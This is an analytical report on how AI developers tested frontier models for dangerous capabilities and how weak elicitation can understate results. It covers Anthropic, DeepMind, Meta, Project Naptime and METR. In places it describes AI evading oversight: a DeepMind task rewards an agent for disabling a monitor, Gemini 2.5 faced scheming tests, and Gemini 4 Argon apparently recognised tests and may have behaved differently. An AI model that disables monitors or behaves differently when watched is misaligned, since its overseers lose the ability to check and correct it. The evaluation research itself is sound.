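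Anthropic concluded that it could be substantially underestimating what outsiders might get from its models, for two reasons. First, it had trained refusals out of Opus, which it considered worse than training a helpful-only model from scratch. The "lower-refusal" model in the March card was therefore a compromise, and the training might have damaged its abilities or made them harder to elicit. Second, Anthropic's prompting and scaffolding were "likely far from optimal", above all for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its teams nevertheless did not believe that Opus had crossed any yellow line.

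Anthropic then tried to quantify the elicitation gap. Assuming three more months of elicitation improvements and no more pretraining (the main phase of training), its teams informally estimated "a roughly 30% chance that the model passes our current ARA Yellow Line". ARA stands for autonomous replication and adaptation, which the five tasks were meant to probe. The teams also estimated a 30% chance of passing at least one yellow line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 5% for cybersecurity. Anthropic cautioned that the lines were likely to change at the next policy update.

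If the three outcomes were independent, these figures would imply about a 53% chance of crossing at least one line. They probably weren't independent, since a better scaffold could help in several areas at once, but the combined chance must be between 30% and 65%. Three months was a natural period to forecast because Anthropic said, in a post that linked to the Opus tests, that it retested its most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

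A reader asked what forecast probability would make Anthropic treat a line as already crossed. The reader noted that the 2023 policy had stressed testing with close to the best available elicitation, so some of the expected improvement arguably belonged in the current result. A contributor to the forecast replied that it was reasonable to continue "basically regardless" of the probability, because a yellow line was already a buffer below the red line, and the red line had its own buffer of six times the effective compute before real danger. Crossing a yellow line obliged Anthropic to pause until it had either put stronger safeguards in place or designed a harder test that could still rule out the red line, and the contributor saw no reason to cause that disruption early. If Anthropic found a technique it expected to push the model over a line, the contributor thought it would rerun the tests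 ahead of schedule. In the meantime, the estimates could guide research on tests and elicitation.

The same person warned against reading too much confidence into the 30%. Their own estimate was uncertain partly because they did not know which yellow lines Anthropic would draw for the next round, whereas the report referred to the current lines. Other contributors might have had the existing tests in mind, so the published figure may average answers to different questions.

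I find the reply persuasive on one point, since a line that triggers a pause loses some of its purpose if a forecast can trigger the pause first. But the reply doesn't answer the reader's question for high forecasts. A 90% forecast would mean the testers thought the current score badly understated what the model could soon do, and Anthropic had published no rule for that case. The forecast was still valuable because it gave outsiders a rough measure of how much the testers trusted their own negative result. OpenAI published nothing similar for o1.

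### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June

Anthropic disclosed much less about its next model. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model solved 64% of problems in an internal agentic coding test, compared with 38% for Opus. Anthropic judged that the increase in effective compute was less than fourfold, so the model did not trigger the full test protocol. Anthropic still ran a range of dangerous-capability tests. The UK government's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version before release, and METR did an initial exploration of the model's autonomy.

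Anthropic acknowledged that refusals could cause tests to underestimate the capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been through safety training. It measured how often the model refused and found that refusals substantially reduced its usefulness for clearly harmful requests, which is evidence about the released version's safeguards more than about its capabilities. Anthropic also used unnamed "internal research techniques" to obtain answers without refusals and estimate how a helpful-only version would have scored. It warned that the estimate might still be too low, because a safety-trained model can hedge an answer without refusing.

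Anthropic did not report training a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the dangerous-capability tests. It had identified the lack of such a model as a weakness in May, and a month later it was again working around refusals. Anthropic did have a helpful-only model of some kind, since human raters compared one with Opus elsewhere in the addendum.

The tests had changed. For autonomy, Anthropic now measured whether the model could write professional-quality code that passed predefined checks, similar to its coding test. In the coding test, the model could search and edit files, run code and correct itself, but had no internet access. For cybersecurity, Anthropic used capture-the-flag challenges. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it combined automated questions with measurements of how much the model helped non-experts.

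Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" in each area and planned to convene its Responsible Scaling Officer, evaluation leads and outside experts if the model exceeded any. The addendum includes neither the thresholds nor the scores. It also omits the number of attempts, the tools available in each dangerous-capability test, and whether the model was fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. Anthropic reported only that capabilities had increased in risky areas and that the model had stayed below the thresholds. Readers in June therefore had no results to check that conclusion against, even though the model was much better at coding than Opus. In March, Anthropic had at least disclosed that Opus failed three tasks and scored 30% on another.

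### The October self-review

On 15 October 2024, the day its revised policy took effect, Anthropic published the findings of its first review of how well it had followed the original policy. On a web page for policy updates, it acknowledged that testers had sometimes left out "basic elicitation techniques", such as best-of-n and chain-of-thought prompting. METR counts chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step, as a bare minimum.

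Anthropic used milder wording in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), where it wrote that it might have been able to elicit "slightly better model performance" with standard techniques. It listed this problem alongside two procedural lapses, finishing one set of evaluations three days late and being unclear about how to record changes to its placeholder tests. It said that the risk was minimal in every case and that its methods still showed it was "sufficiently far from the thresholds". The announcement does not identify which evaluations lacked the techniques.

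Anthropic also wrote on the updates page that "we believe the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* responded, "I don't believe this." Anthropic's claim conflicted with its admission about basic techniques the same day, and with the May report, in which it said it expected that it had substantially under-elicited Opus. But the post accepted that better elicitation would probably not have taken the models in the last round over a threshold.

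A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the policy, then offered a correction in the comments, writing that "there was significant under-elicitation but the distance to the thresholds was large enough" that better elicitation was unlikely to have closed the gap.

The original claim was about the size of the elicitation gap, while the corrected one was about its size relative to the distance to the threshold. The corrected claim is easier to defend and closer to what a release decision needs, but weak elicitation is acceptable at a large distance only if someone has measured that distance. Anthropic had published neither of the two numbers that define it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Opus, its teams had estimated a 30% chance of crossing a yellow line within three months in two areas, which is hard to describe as low. The staff member may have meant the red lines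 or a later round of tests, in which case the statements are compatible.

Anthropic's own benchmark results give some idea of how much the missing techniques can raise scores. In the June addendum, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 88.7% to 90.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 59.4% with step-by-step reasoning and a single answer. It scored 67.2% with five solved examples and a majority vote among 32 answers, a technique related to best-of-n. "Slightly better" describes the MMLU gain well and the GPQA gain less well, and neither test resembles a long hacking task. Anthropic used these techniques to show the model's ordinary abilities at their best, but left them out of some of its dangerous-capability tests.

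The admission also surprised an outside reviewer who had compared several developers' evaluation practices and credited Anthropic with using chain-of-thought prompting. Anthropic had not said so explicitly. The reviewer had inferred it from the discussions of elicitation in the policy and the Opus report, and from conversations with Anthropic staff, and issued a correction in October. If a careful reader with access to employees could not tell whether testers had asked the model to think before answering, ordinary readers of the cards had little chance of judging subtler choices.

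### What the October 2024 policy required

For models that needed comprehensive testing, Anthropic now had to make a case covering threat models, evaluations, elicitation and forecasting. For elicitation, it had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Anthropic promised at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. It also had to explain why its tests had produced their results, and check that poor scores reflected the model's abilities and not a fault in the test.

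This standard was more demanding than what the June addendum had met. The policy called for tests on models without safety training, whereas Anthropic had tested a safety-trained Sonnet and tried to correct for its refusals. The list of minimum measures did not include chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-n, the two techniques that the self-review had just found missing. However, Anthropic would also consider the resources of a realistic attacker, including "expert prompting", which could cover chain-of-thought prompting.

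Anthropic also removed some specific numbers. The 2023 policy had called for using 1% of training compute on elicitation and for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between tests and danger. The new policy instead called for matching the effort Anthropic expected from potential adversaries. Anthropic reasoned that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluations was too immature to support confidence in a precise buffer. Both points are fair, and the 1% figure was arbitrary. But outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic met it if Anthropic had published the amount of compute it used, which it did not do in the March card or the June addendum. Matching an imagined adversary is a matter of judgment, which outsiders can review only if they know what the testers did.

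For comprehensive tests prompted only by better fine-tuning and elicitation, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of improving the tests. The change also let new elicitation techniques accumulate for twice as long before an existing model had to be retested.

Anthropic made forecasts like the one in the Opus report a standing requirement. It would informally estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tests in the next round. It hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judgments about risk, but it did not set a probability at which a forecast would count against a model.

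Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later, with the second addendum. Anthropic again judged ASL-2 safeguards sufficient, after tests that included a joint exercise by the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes.

### How Anthropic reports elicitation now

Anthropic has since removed the elicitation requirement from the policy. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, it uses the word "elicitation" only in the changelog, to describe the 2024 revisions. The policy now centers on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must include capability evaluations and their results for every model it covers. Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, but does not specify what that effort must involve.

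External review could partly make up for this. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and they comment publicly on whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks. However, the policy requires such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, requests one.

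Anthropic has continued to admit weak elicitation in some of its reports. Anthropic (2025) tried the new format in a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work through misaligned actions. In one heading, it acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant capabilities. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on a later model's card, describes one sabotage test as under-elicited, which weakens confidence in its result.

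The 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 rely heavily on comparisons with stronger models. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It also reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about equal to it with safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that the chemical and biological risk from Opus 5 did not exceed that from Mythos 5, and so applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8.

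A comparison of this kind can be valid even when elicitation is somewhat weak, because a mediocre scaffold used on both models may lower their scores by similar amounts and leave their order unchanged. The order can still be misleading if the scaffold suits one model better than the other, as in the 2024 tests, where Opus scored below Claude 2.1 on biological design.

Comparing a model with a more capable one also gives a developer a reason to test less. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, another commentary, notes that Anthropic skipped much of the manual testing for Opus 4.8 on the grounds that Mythos was more capable. The commentator accepted that the model added little risk but disliked skipping the tests, because good testing habits take practice.

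## What did Google DeepMind and Meta disclose?

In March 2024, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a paper about its tests on the Gemini 1.0 models, and put many of the tasks online. It had no published thresholds to compare the results with until it released the Frontier Safety Framework two months later. In July, Meta published Llama 3's weights and described its tests of the model in two papers. It explained its trials with people in some detail and acknowledged that its automated hacking tests had involved very little elicitation.

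### Google DeepMind's tests

Google had already summarized this kind of testing in its technical report for the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023). To test hacking skills, it gave the models a command line and capture-the-flag challenges. It tested the Pro and Ultra models it offered to developers and Gemini Advanced, its paid chat service. Ultra and Gemini Advanced solved various entry-level challenges, but every model struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. Google also graded Ultra and Gemini Advanced on more than 360 closed-ended questions about chemical hazards. Both were finished products with safety training, so refusals may have lowered their scores.

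DeepMind ran the tests for the March paper in January 2024. Its first author, Mary Phuong, outlined them in a talk that July, *Dangerous Capability Evals* (2024). The tests covered hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation (an agent's ability to keep itself running and acquire resources) and self-reasoning (its ability to work out facts about its own situation). In one self-proliferation task, the agent had to build a product that people would pay for. In one self-reasoning task, testers asked the agent for an angry email containing a swear word, but a monitor blocked swear words from its output. The agent could succeed only by noticing and disabling the monitor.

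These agents needed a fair amount of scaffolding to use a terminal and a browser. DeepMind's browser was text-only and listed the elements of each page for the model. The persuasion tests used minimal scaffolding. In them, people talked with a model that tried to gain their trust or talk them into something. At least one close reader could not tell from the paper whether the model in those tests had honesty training, which could have made it worse at lying.

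DeepMind's public repository includes its in-house hacking challenges and its self-proliferation and self-reasoning tasks, according to *model evals for dangerous capabilities*. An outside team can therefore run the same tasks with its own scaffold and see whether the scores rise. This is more useful for judging elicitation than a descriptive paragraph in a model card.

### Measuring a near miss

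DeepMind also tried to measure how far a failing agent was from succeeding. Phuong described three ways to do this. Testers can split a task into smaller ones and use the results to predict the chance of completing the whole task. They can also have a person choose the best of several options the agent proposes at each step. If neither works, they can write a human solution and measure the probability that the agent would have produced it.

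DeepMind combined these into a count of the bits of assistance an agent needs. A bit is one choice between two equally likely options, so picking the best of eight proposals supplies up to three bits (log₂ 8 = 3). If an agent would have produced the human's solution one time in a thousand, handing it that solution supplies about ten bits (−log₂ 0.001 ≈ 10). Both count as failures on a benchmark, but an agent three bits short might succeed with eight times as many attempts or a modest improvement to its scaffold. DeepMind hoped the count would fall smoothly from model to model, so that it could predict when an agent would pass.

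DeepMind split tasks into milestones, started its agents from a prepared state at each one, and ran them a few times there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where every run fails. In one example, an agent fails ten times at each of a task's four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, that record is compatible with about a 9% chance of passing each milestone on any one attempt, which gives about 1 chance in 16,600 of passing all four in a row.

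The implications for an agent in use depend on how much progress it loses when it fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports a chance of finishing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record supports that limit for only ten attempts. A scaffold that saves files and notes moves an agent toward the second case, so forty straight failures can be reassuring evidence for one agent but very weak evidence for another built on the same model.

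The calculation also assumes that the agent in use, whatever its memory or scaffold, is never more likely to pass a milestone than the tested agent was. This assumption fails when there is an elicitation gap, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test itself does not check the assumption.

### What a few weeks of elicitation did for Gemini

DeepMind tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same suite. An outside reader had to piece together its account from the four sources that *model evals for dangerous capabilities* cites: the March paper, the repository, the Frontier Safety Framework and the Gemini 1.5 report. DeepMind scored each capability from 0 to 4, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where its tests of knowledge were still in development. It had not decided in advance which scores would lead it to act, and a model could get the highest possible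 result on some of the tests while still being well below a 4.

The framework DeepMind published in May did not fill that gap. Its critical levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, which only partly overlapped with what DeepMind was testing. The March paper had proposed a critical level for self-proliferation and a tentative score to serve as an early warning, but DeepMind left both out of the framework. Phuong called the link between the tests and the threats very rough.

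Phuong also reported in her talk how much elicitation had raised scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, scored about 20% higher on most of the tests and 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. Shortly before the talk, DeepMind had begun deliberately trying to raise the scores as a red-teaming exercise, and within a few weeks they had risen roughly another 30%. Phuong did not break the 30% down by test or say whether she meant percentage points. Still, a few weeks of work on an existing model apparently raised its scores more than the move to a new generation had.

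Phuong described the work as recent, so it probably contributed little to the earlier scores. That doesn't make Gemini 1.5 Pro dangerous. She said that the tests were well below the level that would justify drastic action, and a model can improve a great deal on easy hacking puzzles without becoming a serious threat. But DeepMind's statement in May that severe risks were beyond present-day models depended on how far those models were from being dangerous. Without a score that marked the danger level, nobody outside DeepMind could work out how much of that gap the extra 30% had closed. Phuong concluded that DeepMind needed harder tests and clear thresholds.

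DeepMind's disclosure is more useful because Anthropic gave no such figure for Claude 3 Opus, but DeepMind made it in a talk that most readers of a model report would never have seen.

### Llama 3 and its human trials

Meta ran two trials to test whether Llama 3 helped people carry out attacks, one for hacking and one for chemical and biological weapons. Both compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet, and Meta found no statistically significant benefit in either.

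The hacking trial in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) involved 62 Meta employees, half of them offensive security experts and half with technical backgrounds in other areas. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack without a language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, the largest version, in a chat window. The researchers counted the phases of the attack each person completed and timed each phase.

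With Llama, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that people's results varied so much that the study could have detected only a large effect. "No significant uplift" is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit to novices, such as the 22% average increase observed.

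The order of the stages adds more uncertainty. Everyone worked for an hour without Llama and then an hour with it, so they may have done better in the second hour because of what they learned in the first. That would make Llama look more useful than it was. Other problems worked against Llama. Some sessions ran into scheduled meetings, some people hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, and an hour is very little time to learn how to get good help from an unfamiliar model. Meta mentioned using helpful-only versions of Llama for its phishing test but not for this trial, so refusals may also have limited the help people got.

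The chemical and biological trial had a better design. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Each team had either two people with no formal training or two with some training and practical experience. Some teams had Llama, which could search the web, read PDFs, run code and retrieve passages from hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded beforehand. Experts then scored the plans on several measures, including scientific accuracy and the probability of success.

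That was a serious attempt at elicitation through tools, and it went further than anything OpenAI or Anthropic described for their biology trials in 2024. But Meta did not say whether it had removed refusals from the models for this trial either, and it did not publish the number of participants or the scores. It said it had enough participants based on a power analysis, which estimates how many a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Meta did not report the effect size it used, so readers can't tell whether the trial would have detected a 20% improvement or only a doubling.

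*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of uplift studies, likewise concluded that no study comparing access to language models with access to the internet had found a significant increase in risk. It is unclear how much weight this agreement deserves, because several small studies could all miss a moderate effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for short time horizons and for samples as small as eight to ten people.

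### Meta's automated hacking tests

Meta put much less effort into helping the model in its automated tests.

| Test | Set-up | Help given to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 250 simulated conversations, with a language model playing the victim | Refusals removed | Human graders gave 405B 2.62 out of 5 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 |
| Autonomous attack | A Kali Linux machine attacking a Windows machine with known vulnerabilities | A loop that ran commands and returned the output | Found open ports and services; every attempt at an exploit failed |
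| Exploiting software flaws | Small puzzle programs | None beyond a plain prompt | 405B scored about 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo |

Meta did not try chain-of-thought prompting or other well-known prompting strategies in its autonomous attack tests. Wan and colleagues conceded that attackers who knew the field well, or who spent more time on prompts, fine-tuning or an agent framework, might do better. But they still judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities". *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports 85 runs in total, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 20 for the 70B version and 23 for the 405B version. The larger total may include other companies' models.

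One phishing result suggests that Meta did not elicit its largest model's full ability. The automatic judge scored 24% of the 70B model's attempts as successful, but only 14% of the 405B model's. The judge may have been unreliable, particularly as Meta used Llama 3 70B both to play the victim and to score the conversations. But when a more capable model does worse than a smaller one, testers should suspect a problem with the set-up before concluding that the model lacks the capability.

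*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) found that language models needed further work before they would be proficient at writing exploits. Google's Project Naptime then gave models basic tools and raised one class of scores from 5% to 100%. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* cited Naptime and agreed that tools and scaffolding could improve the results. Meta planned to explore them in future work, but the new scores it reported came from plain prompts.

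A table at the front of Meta's paper lists the limitations of every test beside its result, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic did. But deferring the work to a later paper makes sense only if the later result can still affect the decision to release the model, and Meta was publishing the weights at the same time.

### Meta's comparison with existing tools

Meta based its conclusion mainly on whether Llama 3 would give attackers something they could not already get, rather than on test scores alone. Llama 3 was no more persuasive at phishing than GPT-4 Turbo or Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model that anyone could already download. Meta also saw no evidence that any language model outperformed ordinary security tools and manual techniques at finding and exploiting flaws in programs of realistic size.

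Comparing a new model with those already available is a reasonable way to judge its release. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, or how much a release raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives. Publishing a model that is no better than one already available adds little risk, even if both could do more than the tests revealed. The comparison with Qwen is also fairly resistant to weak elicitation, since a better scaffold would probably have helped both models.

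The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is weaker because equal scores don't imply equal risk when anyone can modify Llama but GPT-4 Turbo remains under OpenAI's safeguards. Elicitation affects the comparison with ordinary security tools most. Those tools were already mature, while Llama was tested with a plain prompt, so better elicitation would have improved only Llama's results. Meta needed the comparison with security tools in the area where Llama had outscored GPT-4 Turbo.

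Meta also made its finding unusually easy to check. It published the code for its automated tests along with the model's weights, so anyone could rerun the tests with a better scaffold. No outsider could do the same with a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. However, outsiders could start checking Meta's finding only after the model was released.

### Why open weights raise the bar

Meta recommended that companies hosting Llama 3 run it alongside Llama Guard 3, a filter that can block requests for help with cyberattacks. The filter protects hosted services but not copies people run privately. Researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update, reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections.

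A developer that publishes a model's weights is also releasing every model that somebody could make from them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider the distribution of possible variants, and treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. The changes it lists also include merging a model with others, editing its weights directly, and distillation (training one model on another's output). Meta did not train Llama 3 further for its hacking tests.

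*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, gives some idea of what that leaves out. Because OpenAI did the malicious fine-tuning itself, it could report that the training improved the model's performance, especially in biology. It concluded that the release might add some new biological risk but would not significantly advance what frontier models could do.

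Even a thorough test of this kind can use only the methods that exist at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements after release can take a model well beyond what its safety tests showed. This became a problem for Llama 3 within two months of its release, when OpenAI launched o1-preview and showed how much a model could gain from training to reason at length. A reader of *model evals for dangerous capabilities* pointed out that if a developer tests an open-weight model without that kind of training, the results will significantly underestimate what others can build once they reproduce the recipe. Meta could not have included such training in its tests in July 2024. It could have left a margin for unexpected gains, but it published no threshold from which to measure one.

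In 2024 that may not have mattered much, because Llama 3 failed every attempt at an autonomous exploit and closed models were generally ahead of open ones. The gaps have since narrowed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that the best models came within five points of an estimate for human experts. With margins that small, a gain as large as the one DeepMind got from a few weeks' work could change a below-threshold finding.

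### Other developers, and the reports since 2024

Most other large developers published nothing of this kind in 2024. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* concluded that xAI, Amazon and others "seem to be doing nothing" to test for dangerous capabilities, and that Microsoft had a deployment safety board but no apparent plan for such tests. It does not discuss Mistral, the French developer, by name. DeepSeek still had no reported biological or chemical tests for its R1 model in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). xAI eventually began testing, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes assessments of weapons-related knowledge, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

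Google's reporting first became less timely and later more extensive. Fortune (2025) found that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, apparently violating its commitments to governments. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the later technical report, describes scheming tests by an outside group, which judged the model not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. The group tested a preview version labeled 05-06, which suggests it did so after the launch.

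In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached an early warning level for helping people with few resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* explains that this version gets extra time to generate and combine several lines of thought in parallel. Google had also given it new training, so the result can't be attributed to the extra computing time alone. But a developer that tested only the faster version of such a model would have learned little about what the slower one could do.

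Google's autumn 2026 documentation for Gemini 4 Argon is much longer, with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Google wrote that it could not rule out that, without mitigations, the model was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and a lower, tracked level for evading oversight. It had therefore added safeguards. Weak elicitation undermines this kind of finding less, because Google was no longer claiming that the capability was absent. It would still matter for any higher level that Google did rule out.

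The length did not make the results easy to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant, and that Google had switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He also noted that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognize when it was being tested, and that the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, better tools and prompts may not show what it would do outside testing. Two weeks after Argon, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that selected cybersecurity companies would get it first, partly to test it before the wider release.

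Meta now has a policy with thresholds, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and publishes a safety and preparedness report with its main models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and concludes that the remaining risk from using the model within Meta AI, the company's own assistant, is acceptable. An outside security firm, Irregular, also tested Muse Spark on multi-stage attack scenarios and shorter tasks. Its report, *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes the model as having solid basic knowledge of the field.

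The June 2026 report on a later version, Muse Spark Contemplating, has a section of less than a page on how Meta set up its evaluations. For chemical and biological risks, Meta (2026) wrote about two pages on what the model could do and five on safeguards. It gave the model's strong record of refusing hazardous requests as a reason for releasing it within Meta AI. That is a sound reason when Meta runs the model on its own computers and can keep the refusals in place. It would not have justified publishing the weights of Llama 3, because Meta could not have kept refusals in place once other people had the weights.

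## How much can better elicitation change a result?

A few experiments have measured the elicitation gap directly, by testing the same model with different elicitation methods and comparing the scores. In one of them, security researchers at Google showed how much plain prompts can understate a model's ability. A month later, in July 2024, Meta was still using plain prompts to score Llama 3's hacking ability. Any improvement found in these experiments is a minimum estimate of the gap, since an untried method might work better. The published improvements range from nothing detectable to a rise from 5% to 100%.

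### Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests were unrealistically hard. In each test, a model received the source code of a small program and had to find an input that would crash it or make it misbehave. The model had to reply with only that input, in a fixed format and without any reasoning, and could not run the program. Human researchers find such flaws by making a guess, running the program and revising the guess.

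Naptime, the Google team's framework, let models work in a similar way by giving them room to reason, a tool for browsing code, a Python interpreter, and a debugger for watching the program run. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked every claimed success. The table gives scores on the buffer overflow tests, where a model must exploit a memory flaw to make a program print a result it could not normally produce. A score of 1 means the model passed every test.

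| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The much-quoted rise from 5% to 100% compares the 0.05 that Meta published for GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime's score after ten or more attempts. Most of the gain came from tools and space to reason, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.71 on a single attempt. Extra attempts with Meta's prompt helped much less. They produced only half-credit solutions, which a model could get by sending an input of roughly the right length. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected those scores to level off around 0.50.

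The same tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 over 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Two likely reasons are that smaller models have trouble chaining several tool calls and that the prompt never mentioned that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72. Its low score with the first Naptime prompt therefore came mostly from the instructions rather than from the model's limits.

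On a second set of tests, advanced memory corruption, the gains were smaller and harder to attribute. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 with Meta's prompt. Adding AddressSanitizer, a program that reliably detects memory errors, doubled the score to 0.32, although the model did nothing differently. Naptime's tools raised it only to 0.36 on one attempt, but to 0.76 over 20 attempts.

Part of that 0.76 came from a mistake in the tests. Many of the programs contained a safety check that was easy to trigger, so a model could cause a crash without finding the intended flaw. With the check removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts fell to 0.55, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's single-attempt score was slightly lower with Naptime (0.22) than with Meta's prompt and AddressSanitizer (0.27), a difference small enough to be noise.

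Passing these tests did not make the models dangerous. Every puzzle contained a bug, and the model always knew how to deliver its input, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Meta had concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking, and that may well have been right, even though the scores it cited were far too low.

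### What training and scaffolding added to GPT-4

In March, METR (2024) published a broader measurement, meant to show how much capability a developer, or someone who stole the model, might add after testing. It built agents on several versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, server repair and research questions.

| GPT-4 agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
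| Raw pretrained model, simple scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| June 2023 release, same scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 release, with METR's best scaffold | 38% (±6) |

The first gain came from OpenAI's post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and use tools. It was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. The second gain, which was not statistically significant, came from METR's work on prompts and tools and from a reward model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The reward model was trained on 8,947 human ratings.

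METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically more capable. The 5% starting point is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and did not train the model on human demonstrations, so 38% is not an upper limit. METR also chose some groups of tasks because a related agent had already succeeded at a few of them. This may have inflated all the differences, since tasks of middling difficulty show improvements most clearly.

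More scaffolding did not always help. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. One of them performed very poorly until METR truncated long outputs and set time limits on commands. A developer that reports using a public scaffold, as OpenAI did for one of its GPT-4o coding tests, may therefore have used one that performs worse than a simple scaffold.

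METR's 8-point gain is much smaller than the Naptime result, but the two experiments had different baselines and tasks. METR's simple agent could already reason and run code, the main things missing from Meta's test. Cybersecurity made up 2% of the weight in METR's suite, while question answering and reasoning made up about 60%, and a debugger helps little with science questions.

### METR's tests of GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1

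Later that year, METR also estimated the gap for particular models by reviewing failed runs. It ran GPT-4o with a simple scaffold on 77 tasks (86 according to OpenAI's card) and found that the model did about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, with a large margin of error. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR judged that 78 of these mistakes (51%) were spurious and 68 (45%) reflected real limits. The other six would need fixes that might hurt the model on other tasks. The most common mistakes were bad reasoning, flawed plans and submitting an answer too early.

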